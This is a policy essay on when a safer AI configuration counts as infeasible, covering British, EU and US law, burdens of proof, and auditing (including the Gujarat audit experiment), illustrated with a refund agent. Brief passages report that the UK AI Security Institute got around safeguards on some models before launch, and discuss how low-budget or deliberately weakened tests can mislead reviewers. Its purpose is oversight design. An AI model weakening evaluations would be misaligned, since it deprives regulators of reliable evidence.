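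An AI regulator could copy the database at little cost. Each entry would give the task, the alternative, the reason for refusing it and the regulator's decision. Reporting should be compulsory, because a voluntary database can easily miss the decision that matters most. A 1993 EPA record shows that state and local agencies were then submitting their decisions voluntarily.

### British law and gross disproportion

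The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case on that phrase is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which arose after a miner died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that supporting all its roadways would cost too much.

The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, which the Board had not shown.

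Safety engineers write the test as an inequality. A firm may refuse a measure only if

*C* > *k* × *H*

where *C* is the cost of the measure, *H* is the value of the harm it is expected to avoid, and *k* is the disproportion factor. Setting *k* at 1 gives an ordinary cost-benefit test. A higher *k* requires the firm to spend more than the harm is worth on paper, which gives some protection against estimates that are too low.

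The courts have never fixed *k*, and neither has the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's main workplace safety regulator. As a starting point, nuclear inspectors have used figures from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Guidance for offshore oil and gas has treated about 6 as a minimum.

Whether the phone company could refuse the drafting option depends on *k*. At £30 of harm per wrong refund, drafting avoids £21,600 of harm a year and costs £72,000, or 3.3 times as much. The company could refuse it if *k* were 3 but not if *k* were 10.

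That sum leaves out rare disasters. If the agent sends refunds itself, it could lose £200,000 in one night, compared with £2,000 under drafting. If the chance of such a night is *p* a year, the harm avoided rises by £198,000 × *p*. With *k* at 3, the company must adopt drafting once *p* reaches about 1.2%, or one bad night in roughly 80 years. The company can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance with any realistic trial, so it could get either answer by adjusting its guess.

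The main objection to using the British test for AI is that, although it addresses the right question, its result can depend on the size of a risk that nobody knows. A regulator can limit this problem by publishing weights for common harms and by making a firm adopt a safety measure if the test would require it under a plausible estimate of the risk.

### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this duty does not take cost into account. If a provider could make an employer's applicant-ranking system slightly fairer for €50 million, it would have to spend the money.

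The Commission's first draft was similarly strict, requiring reduction "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this wording is unworkable because a provider can always add one more precaution. They favoured a test of reasonableness, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and the usefulness it sacrifices. They illustrated the loss of usefulness with speed limits. Limiting cars to 5 kilometres an hour would make them much safer, but too slow to be useful.

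Their best evidence comes from medical devices, where EU law already used "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that let manufacturers consider cost. After the standard changed, certifiers reported that manufacturers no longer knew when they had reduced risk enough. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" precautions as proof of compliance, which seems to have meant good industry practice.

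Fraser and Bello y Villarino saw a particular danger in letting industry practice set the standard for AI. Google had announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. If a leading company lowers its standards for commercial reasons, the legal standard could fall too.

There is also a serious case against reasonableness, much of which Fraser and Bello y Villarino set out. Providers would have to judge how much discrimination or lost privacy is worth a given saving, often before anyone has used the system, and they have a commercial interest in deciding in their own favour. Even judges, who unlike providers have a constitutional role in making such trade-offs, find them difficult. Under a strict rule, reckless firms would also know that the regulator won't listen to complaints about expense.

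Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that the law should weight the comparison towards safety, and that regulators and affected groups should help decide what is acceptable. They suggest the British test as a compromise. The medical-device history supports them on one point, that a ban on considering cost may only hide the calculation. But their solution depends on a regulator that will set the values, because otherwise providers would decide for themselves what is reasonable.

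The final Act dropped "as far as possible" and covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, goes further and reads the high-risk rules as applying the British test, under which providers can stop when more safety would be grossly disproportionate. This reading is sensible, but Article 9 doesn't mention gross disproportion. The courts will have little chance to settle the question before the duty starts in December 2027.

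### How the tests compare

This table applies each test to the phone company's drafting option, assuming the company has £50 million in revenue and is typical of its industry. The tests come from other fields, so the results are only illustrations.

| Test | When cost excuses a firm | Must the company adopt drafting? |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace law | When it threatens the whole industry | Yes, since £72,000 is 0.14% of revenue |
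| US air permits | When it is out of line with what similar firms pay | Yes, if others pay £100 or more to prevent a wrong refund |
| British law | When it is grossly disproportionate to the harm | Yes if *k* is 10; if *k* is 3, it depends on the risk of a disaster |
| EU AI Act, read literally | Never | Yes |
| EU AI Act, as Teichmann reads it | As in British law | As in British law |

### A draft definition for AI

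The following draft takes its standard from American workplace law and its treatment of cost from British law. It assumes that the duty to adopt safer alternatives covers only a short list of dangerous permissions. The numbers are judgements that a regulator should revise with experience.

An alternative is feasible if it can meet the performance floor within six months, even if it is not in use elsewhere. Performance above the floor does not count. If an alternative can do only part of the work, it is infeasible only for the rest. Cost makes an alternative infeasible only if it exceeds three times the harm avoided (ten times if the harm is physical or irreversible) and would also end or sharply reduce a service that people outside the firm rely on. The test is what a typical firm with the same kind of deployment could do. A firm's own finances or staffing can justify up to 12 more months,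 but not an exemption. Losing business to a competitor does not make an alternative infeasible.

Another firm's existing use of the alternative for similar work is strong evidence that it is feasible. But requiring such evidence would let every firm wait for another to go first, even though a deployer can usually test a narrower tool itself.

However, deployers shouldn't have to invent anything. The power to require new technology makes more sense when applied to developers. For example, a regulator could give developers two years to find a way to remove hazardous knowledge so that retraining doesn't restore it. The regulator should first have evidence that a method is within reach, as OSHA did with fracking.

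**Loss of performance.** A firm that wants credit for performance above the floor should argue for a higher floor at the start, before it knows which product the floor will favour.

The second sentence of this clause prevents one difficult task from excusing a whole deployment. Suppose a clerk can send ordinary refunds in time, but customers stranded abroad need money within minutes. The agent could keep its power to send emergency refunds, up to a low limit, but lose its power to send ordinary ones. OSHA similarly lets employers rely on respirators for the few jobs where nothing better works, but still requires them to control dust elsewhere.

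**Cost and delay.** California's refinery rule bars refusals based solely on cost, whereas the British test allows them if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The draft combines the two by requiring the firm to show harm to other people as well as expense. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote guidance on medical devices that similarly distinguishes a precaution that makes a device too expensive for patients to get from one that only costs the manufacturer money.

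Under this clause, the phone company would have to adopt drafting if refunds were on the list. Drafting costs 3.3 times the harm, before counting any disaster, but the company would still go on giving refunds. A charity that runs a debt helpline could keep its current configuration if the safer one cost £40,000 a year, avoided £5,000 of financial harm that the charity could put right, and forced the helpline to close.

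Under this clause, no cost is high enough to make a safer alternative to an internal tool infeasible, because no outsider relies on the tool. That harshness is tolerable only because the list is short. If a legislature extended the duty to every office agent, it should drop the second condition and rely on the multiple alone.

Delay should postpone the change but not cancel it, with a person approving each payment in the meantime.

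A firm's finances shouldn't determine how much risk it imposes on others, because a firm with little money can do as much damage as a rich one. Judging feasibility by industry is awkward for AI, though, because phone companies, airlines and shops may all run the same kind of refund agent. The draft therefore compares firms by deployment. The regulator could use OSHA's threshold of 1% of revenue to check whether a typical firm can afford an alternative. OSHA's threshold of 10% of profit is less useful, because many AI start-ups have no profit.

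Small firms have a good objection to this approach in the silica case, where they exceeded the thresholds but the industry as a whole did not. The problem should be milder for permissions. A ventilation system costs a small foundry nearly as much as a large one, whereas a shop that sends 20 refunds a month needs only 40 minutes of a clerk's time, at two minutes each. A firm that had people do all of the work last year will also struggle to show that it can't afford to have them do part of it now.

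A firm that adopts a slower but safer configuration may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a reason to apply the duty to both, since otherwise any firm could cite a rival as an excuse and none would change. American workplace law similarly protects an industry's competitive structure but not each firm's place in it.

Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. The duty can cover anyone who sells or uses an AI system in the country. That is enough for the phone company, whose customers can't get their refunds from a firm abroad, but not for a developer competing for customers worldwide. If those customers switched to a riskier foreign model, the rule would move the hazard without reducing it. The regulator, not the developer, should decide whether such a switch is likely for the market as a whole. Otherwise every developer would claim that its own customers would switch.

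## Who has to prove what

A definition of "infeasible" settles a dispute only when the facts are clear. When they are not, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Lawyers use this phrase for both the burden of production, which is the duty to bring some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing the point if the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose the phone company claims that having clerks send its refunds would take too long. If it had only the burden of production, it could submit a manager's statement about staffing, and the regulator would have to prove the statement wrong. If it had the burden of persuasion, it would lose whenever the manager and the regulator's expert were equally convincing.

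The burden of persuasion matters most where tests are weak. Even if drafting cuts wrong refunds from 1% to 0.5%, a test of 300 cases per configuration will probably miss the difference. A regulator that had to prove the difference from this test would usually lose despite being right. If the company instead had to prove that its agent was as safe as drafting, it would usually lose even when that was true. For a disaster that happens once in a million refunds, no affordable test could prove either side's case, so whichever side had the burden would lose.

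Courts in civil cases usually ask only which account is more likely. That standard makes sense if the two possible mistakes are equally costly. More generally, if wrongly banning a configuration costs *A* and wrongly allowing it costs *B*, a regulator keeps the expected cost lowest by allowing it only when the chance that it is acceptable exceeds

*B* / (*A* + *B*)

The required probability is 50% if wrongly allowing the configuration does as much harm as wrongly blocking it, and 90% if it does nine times as much. Putting the burden of persuasion on the firm is a fairly mild measure because it changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. For irreversible harms, a drafter may also need to raise the standard of proof.

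### Workplace safety law

In Britain, under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, anyone accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable, such as an employer, must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. According to i-law's *Defence of reasonable practicability*, the prosecution must first prove only that the work created a risk. It does not have to identify a specific breach.

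In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, partly because defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). The same reasoning applies to a safer-alternatives rule, since a firm that has analysed the alternatives already has the evidence on file.

Reversing the burden is more controversial in criminal law, because it lets a court convict someone who might be innocent. *Health and safety prosecutions*, a note by the law firm CMS, reports that one Crown Court judge read section 40 as requiring employers only to bring enough evidence to raise the issue. The Court of Appeal settled the disagreement in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), according to another CMS note, *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*. The court kept the full burden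 on employers, partly because they know best what they could have done and partly because the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. An AI rule that relied on civil fines would be easier to defend.

American workplace safety law divides the burden of proof between the agency and the employer. When OSHA accuses an employer of breaking a specific standard, the agency must prove that the standard applied, that the employer did not follow it, that workers were exposed to the hazard, and that the employer knew or should have known. The employer can then plead infeasibility, but it must prove that it could not follow the standard and that it either protected workers in another way or had no feasible way to do so. A roofing firm with nowhere to fix a guard rail would still have to explain why it did not use harnesses.

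If no specific standard exists, OSHA can still cite an employer for failing to deal with a serious, recognised hazard, but the burden moves to the agency to prove that a feasible remedy existed. *National Realty* (1973) concerned a foreman who died while riding on the side of a loader. A federal appeals court cancelled the citation because the agency had not shown what the company should have done to prevent such rides.

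This division would work for AI too. If the regulator has listed a permission as dangerous, the firm knows in advance what it will have to justify. If an official objects to something unlisted, the official should have to say what the firm could have done instead.

### Product liability and the AI LEAD Act

In many American states, an injured person who sues over a product's design must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For a lawnmower, that may mean paying an engineer to design a better guard. California also offers an easier route. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

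The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply the usual rule to AI. A claimant would have to prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant would not have to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause.

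The bill's wording may leave a way around the requirement, which covers claims that a developer designed a product without reasonable care. The bill also creates strict liability for products in an "unreasonably dangerous" condition, and that provision does not mention an alternative design.

The bill would hold deployers liable in fewer cases. If the phone company licensed a finished refund agent and used it as intended, a customer would normally have to sue the developer, even though the phone company let the agent send money. A company that built its own agent on a rented model would probably count as a developer.

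A safer-alternatives rule could make these lawsuits easier to win, because under the bill a product that breaks a safety regulation is automatically defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. But PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Claimants do not have to wait for the bill to bring a design claim. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let one over a chatbot proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That would put a burden of production on developers before anyone was hurt.

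### Less discriminatory algorithms

Discrimination law is the closest existing model for AI, because it already asks whether a firm could have used a better algorithm. The question comes up in cases of disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe how the burden moves in an American employment case:

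1. The claimant shows that the practice has a worse effect on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant proves that the employer could have met the same need with less disparity and without undue hardship.

The last step is very hard for someone challenging a large AI model. The claimant would seemingly have to train a rival model, while the employer withholds its data as a trade secret. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models and using a formula to estimate from them how fair and accurate a large one could be. If the disputed model falls well short of the estimate, a better one should exist. They tested the method on synthetic data. The method needs a sample of the employer's training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on, so the claimant would still depend on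 the employer for evidence.

Less discriminatory models exist partly because training involves random choices, such as the order of the training data. Two models can be equally accurate overall but reject different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a firm that makes some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than the one it started with.

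American lenders have long looked for such models. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders do this. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity shrinks. A few described training thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the target. One engineer called drop-one an old method that no longer works.

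In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about four million small models on public data about income, employment and mortgages to measure what repeated training can achieve. The computing cost about $165. Models trained the same way often differed by about 20% in disparity but usually by less than 5% in accuracy. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. A real lender might gain less, because it has far more data and its models would probably vary less.

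Hays and colleagues also offer a partial answer to the complaint that nobody can prove a negative. Suppose a firm trains one model and then *m* more by the same random process. Under their assumptions, the firm can be 95% confident that the chance of the next model beating the best so far is at most

1 − (20*m* + 1)^(−1/*m*)

This is about 7% after 100 models and 1% after 1,000. If the best model has a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups, the next model can reduce it by at most 10 points, so the expected gain from training it is at most about 0.7 points after 100 models and 0.1 after 1,000. The firm can stop once that gain is worth less than the cost of another model.

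The calculation covers only the process the firm chose. It cannot show that the firm would have found nothing by using different data or having a person make the decision. An outsider can help by naming an option the firm left out of its search.

### How much performance a firm must give up

Lenders disagree about when a fairer model performs well enough to count as an alternative. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists several tests they use. The fairer model may have to perform within one or two percentage points of the original, fall within the original's margin of error, or beat an earlier version of the lender's own system. The last test would be useful for AI agents too. If the phone company was satisfied with last year's agent, it will struggle to argue that a safer agent with better results than that one doesn't perform well enough.

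In practice, the business side of the lender usually decides whether an alternative performs well enough. Some firms that Black and colleagues heard about tolerated no loss of performance. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well a model separates good borrowers from bad if the original scored 0.50. The vendor pointed out that the same firms might let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. A regulator could use this inconsistency as evidence against a lender's claim that an alternative is infeasible.

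The firm's purpose also needs proof. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a business objective that justifies disparities in lending. Yet some lenders interviewed were comfortable citing lost profit as a justification. Others wrote documents mainly to satisfy examiners, which suggests that a burden of production alone may lead firms to produce more paperwork without changing their models.

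### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Lenders searched for fairer models mainly because federal examiners expected it, and that pressure has weakened. In April 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises many lenders, said in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based only on statistics. President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability the same month.

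The CFPB then proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The agency published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognises disparate-impact liability remains an open question. The CFPB says in *12 CFR Part 1002* that it does not, whereas Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does. One lawsuit against the CFPB's rule is pending in the District of Columbia (NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration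 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them). Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*).

An AI rule should assign the burden of proof in the statute itself, because an agency can abandon an examiner's expectation with a memo and rewrite a regulation in months.

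### Making high-risk AI unlawful until justified

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose putting nearly the whole burden of proof on developers. Before anyone could use a high-risk system, its developer would have to show a licensing agency that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that lawsuits and fines come too late for people AI has already harmed, many of whom have no practical way to seek redress. The developer also has information that everyone else lacks.

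Critics can object that a developer would have to prove a negative, since no test can show that a system never discriminates. A licensing agency could partly address this objection by setting thresholds that a developer can test, such as an error rate below 1%. Such thresholds would not work for very rare disasters, where the developer would need to rely on limits on what the system can do.

Small firms complain that a large bank can spread the cost of a licence over millions of customers, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for a decision. Shared analyses from vendors would help firms that buy common products, but not a small developer with a new product.

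Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital tool saves 100 lives a year if it works, but one such tool in ten is so flawed that it would cause 300 deaths before anyone withdrew it. A six-month review that caught every flawed tool would prevent an average of 30 deaths per tool reviewed, but would lead to 45 by delaying the tools that work. On these invented figures, the review would do more good than harm only if it took less than four months.

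The objection about delay is much weaker for the phone company, because its customers can still get refunds from clerks. It is weaker still if the requirement applies to one permission rather than the whole system. The agent could then draft refunds from the first day while the company gathered evidence that the agent needed to send them itself.

### A way to split the burden

A rule could require each side to prove the points on which it has better access to the evidence. The firm would have to prove its purpose and any claim that an alternative is infeasible. California already requires refineries to demonstrate infeasibility in writing. A challenger would only need to name a plausible alternative.

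| Question | Who must persuade the reviewer |
|---|---|
| What result does the firm need, and how high is the performance floor? | The firm |
| Is there another option worth examining? | The challenger, who only has to show that it is plausible |
| Is that option safer? | The firm must disprove this if the option removes a listed permission; otherwise the challenger must prove it |
| Is it infeasible? | The firm |

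An alternative is plausible if the challenger describes it clearly enough to test and gives a reason to think it could work, such as another firm's use of it. The challenger would not have to build or test it. The firm would have to run the tests and share the results, because it has the system and the data.

Listed permissions are treated differently because removing a permission limits what can go wrong even if the model fails, whereas swapping models may not. This treatment resembles the wetlands presumption. The firm could still overcome the presumption with evidence that the alternative would create a worse hazard.

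Under this split, a firm would not have the unreasonable task of proving a negative about every system anyone might invent. It would answer only for the categories of alternatives in the rule and for those that challengers named. A competitor could still abuse the process by sending in a new suggestion every week, so the reviewer should be able to dismiss weak ones quickly, and a firm should not have to answer the same suggestion twice in a year without new evidence.

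### The split applied to a refund dispute

Suppose sending refunds is a listed permission, and a consumer group challenges the phone company's agent. The group proposes that the agent draft refunds and clerks send them, and points to a broadband company that works this way. The group also suggests replacing the top-tier model with a smaller one.

The company says its purpose is to pay refunds within an hour. It has to prove that customers need refunds that fast, but complaints in its own records rise only after three days, so the reviewer sets the floor at three days.

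The company next argues that it has too few clerks. In a busy month it handles 20,000 refunds, which at two minutes each would take 667 hours, or between four and five full-time staff. It has two clerks and would need four months to hire more. The draft definition of feasibility allows an alternative six months to meet the floor, so the claim fails.

Finally, the company produces a test in which both configurations made three errors in 300 cases. This does not show that drafting is safer, but the company loses on that point because drafting removes a listed permission, which puts the burden of proof on the company. A test of the smaller model is just as inconclusive, but the group has the burden there, so the company keeps its top-tier model.

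If the group had to prove its whole case, as in most product liability claims, it would probably lose on drafting too, because it would need thousands of trials of each configuration and has no access to the agent.

The result could still be wrong. If drafting prevents no errors, the company will spend about £150,000 a year on clerks, assuming every month is that busy, and its only benefit will be a lower cap on what it can lose in one night. But the company can run a larger test and reopen the case, which the consumer group could not have done.

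## Whether regulators and auditors can judge infeasibility claims

Requiring a firm to prove that a safer alternative is infeasible does little good if the reviewer can't tell whether its claim is sound. The firm knows much more than the reviewer, a problem economists call information asymmetry. In the refund dispute, the phone company runs the tests, employs the clerks and keeps the accounts. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it keeps the agent it wanted if its claim succeeds.

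The knowledge gap between company and regulator is wider when a developer claims infeasibility than when a deployer does. Suppose an AI laboratory says it can't remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from its next model without making the model useless to doctors. The laboratory has the training data, the unreleased model, the records of computing costs and the results of any removal it has tried, and it saves time and money if removal looks impractical. A deployer may know little more than the regulator, because it rents the model and repeats what its supplier told it.

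None of this requires anyone to lie, since a firm can truthfully report poor results from an alternative it barely prepared.

### How checkable the claims are

| Claim | What the reviewer needs | How far a check can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "The smaller model can't do the task" | The model, the test cases and the instructions the firm gave the model | Usually settles it |
| "It would take too long" | Work records, suppliers' delivery dates | Settles most of it |
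| "It would cost too much" | Accounts, payroll records, quotes | Settles past costs but not forecasts |
| "It would create a worse hazard" | A test, or incident records from firms that use it | Settles common failures but not rare ones |
| "No safer method exists" | Experts who know what others have tried | Can refute the claim but never confirm it |

A claim that a smaller model fails at a task is the easiest to check, because the reviewer can rerun the test. The reviewer should also add new cases and give the model instructions written for it.

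The reviewer also needs a large enough testing budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that low-budget tests can make a model's hacking abilities look weaker than they are. The same error helps a firm claiming that a safer model is infeasible, because a low-budget test can make that model look less useful than it is.

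Reviewing cost claims takes accounting skill more than AI expertise, and the claims often rest on one or two assumptions. If the phone company says that having clerks send refunds would cost £288,000 a year, the reviewer can work backwards to find that it assumed eight minutes per refund. Records from before the company had an AI agent might show that clerks took two minutes, which would reduce the cost to £72,000.

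Developers' costs are harder to determine because many developers control the chips they use. A laboratory that runs a safer model on its own chips could value the chip time at the price it charges customers or at what it pays for the chips and electricity. If the first figure is four times the second, the laboratory could report a $10 million cost as $40 million without making a false statement. The higher figure may be right if the laboratory would otherwise have rented out every chip. The rule should require developers to report both figures.

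When a firm claims that no safer method exists, the reviewer can judge only how well the firm searched, and doing so requires following the research closely.

### What public bodies can do today

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government, is among the public bodies best equipped to rerun a developer's tests. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The government has since promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

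AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Access returned after 17 days, but a regulator with 30 days to rule on a claim would have lost more than half of that time. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work, though this administration or a later one could harden it again.

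*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers over access to models and of independent verification of safety claims. It points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If a company claimed that a safer configuration was infeasible and AISI showed that it worked, nobody would have to act on the result.

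Something similar may already have happened. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic launched them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both. The accusation does not show that the release was wrong, because a developer can fix a weakness between the test and the launch.

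The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives British ministers some power to regulate AI safety, particularly over illegal AI-generated content. They had not used it by October, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on developers' agreement to test their models. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, far less than AISI's budget. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't tell what a developer had to show under an unpublished framework.

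The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. But it had only about 125 staff in 2025, and they also write guidance and promote European AI. Its powers are for enforcing the AI Act's existing duties, which don't include comparing alternatives.

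Refinery inspectors in California have an easier job in some ways than an AI regulator would. They can enter a site, interview workers, demand the file on any rejected recommendation and ban the use of dangerous equipment. A fee on refineries pays for a specialist team, which covers only 11 sites. Yet their agency, Cal/OSHA, struggles to fill its posts, 32% of which were vacant in 2023–24, according to a 2025 report by the California State Auditor. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with richer employers and watch many more firms.

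California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also depends on verification. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, the law relies on developers, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own precautions, and on public bodies to check their claims. The paper adds that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so California has started relying on developers before it can fully verify what they report.

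### The Gujarat audit experiment

Public agencies can't check everything, so many safety rules rely on private auditors, whom the audited firm usually chooses and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when firms don't choose or pay their auditors.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

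Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which changed four things:

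1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

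The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers repeated readings at some of these plants as well, so the researchers could compare the two groups. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just under it. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

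Plants under the new system also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting the electricity, for plants far above the limit.

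The experiment suggests two inexpensive checks for AI. False readings bunched just below the pollution limit, so a regulator could look for rejected alternatives that bunch just below the performance floor. A single alternative that scores 94% against a floor of 95% isn't evidence of misreporting, but a regulator should inspect a consultant whose clients' alternatives nearly all score 94%. Low audit fees were also a warning sign in Gujarat, so a regulator could similarly check whether a firm's computing bill is large enough to cover the trials it reports, such as 5,000 trials of an alternative.

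### What may not transfer to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although other evidence in their data suggests that paying for accuracy helped. A legislature that adopted random assignment without the repeat readings would be relying on a design the experiment did not test.

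Pollution is also easier to measure. Two engineers who sample the same pipe by the same method should get similar readings if the plant's output is steady. AI test results vary more. If a configuration fails about 5% of the time, two honest tests of 300 cases each could easily differ by three percentage points, so a bonus for accuracy would have to ignore differences that small. A cost forecast can't be checked until the year is over.

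In the first year, Gujarat's 42 audit firms offered to do more audits than the new system needed. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model. If only three can, and two have worked for the developer, only one is left without a conflict of interest, and the auditor can't be chosen at random. Random assignment should work better for common products such as refund agents, which many more firms could learn to test.

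The plants were small or medium-sized, each with less than about $2 million invested, whereas a frontier developer can afford to fight an auditor's findings in court. Plant operators also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls that day. An AI developer with advance notice could prepare a deliberately weakened version of the safer alternative. Auditors should therefore build the alternative themselves or compare it with one that another firm uses.

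### Conflicts of interest

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits of leading AI companies and borrows several safeguards from older kinds of auditing. These include public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and its client, and limits on selling other services to the client. The proposal treats a client's fees as "material" if they could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. A drafter could make this test easier to enforce by setting a numerical threshold, such as 10% of the auditor's income.

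Gujarat's experience suggests that such safeguards aren't enough while the firm chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors there already faced limits on repeat business and could lose their certificates, but many still filed false reports. Registers show the regulator that an auditor has a reason to please a client, but they don't remove that reason.

Random assignment doesn't remove every conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. An expert with shares in one laboratory has a reason to judge it leniently and its rivals harshly, regardless of who pays the fee.

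People in this field also change employers often. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives developers' risk summaries under SB 53. These moves are not evidence of bias in the report, but they suggest that banning everyone with past or future links to a developer would leave very few reviewers. It seems better to ban reviewers who hold shares in a developer or recently worked for one, and to require disclosure of other links.

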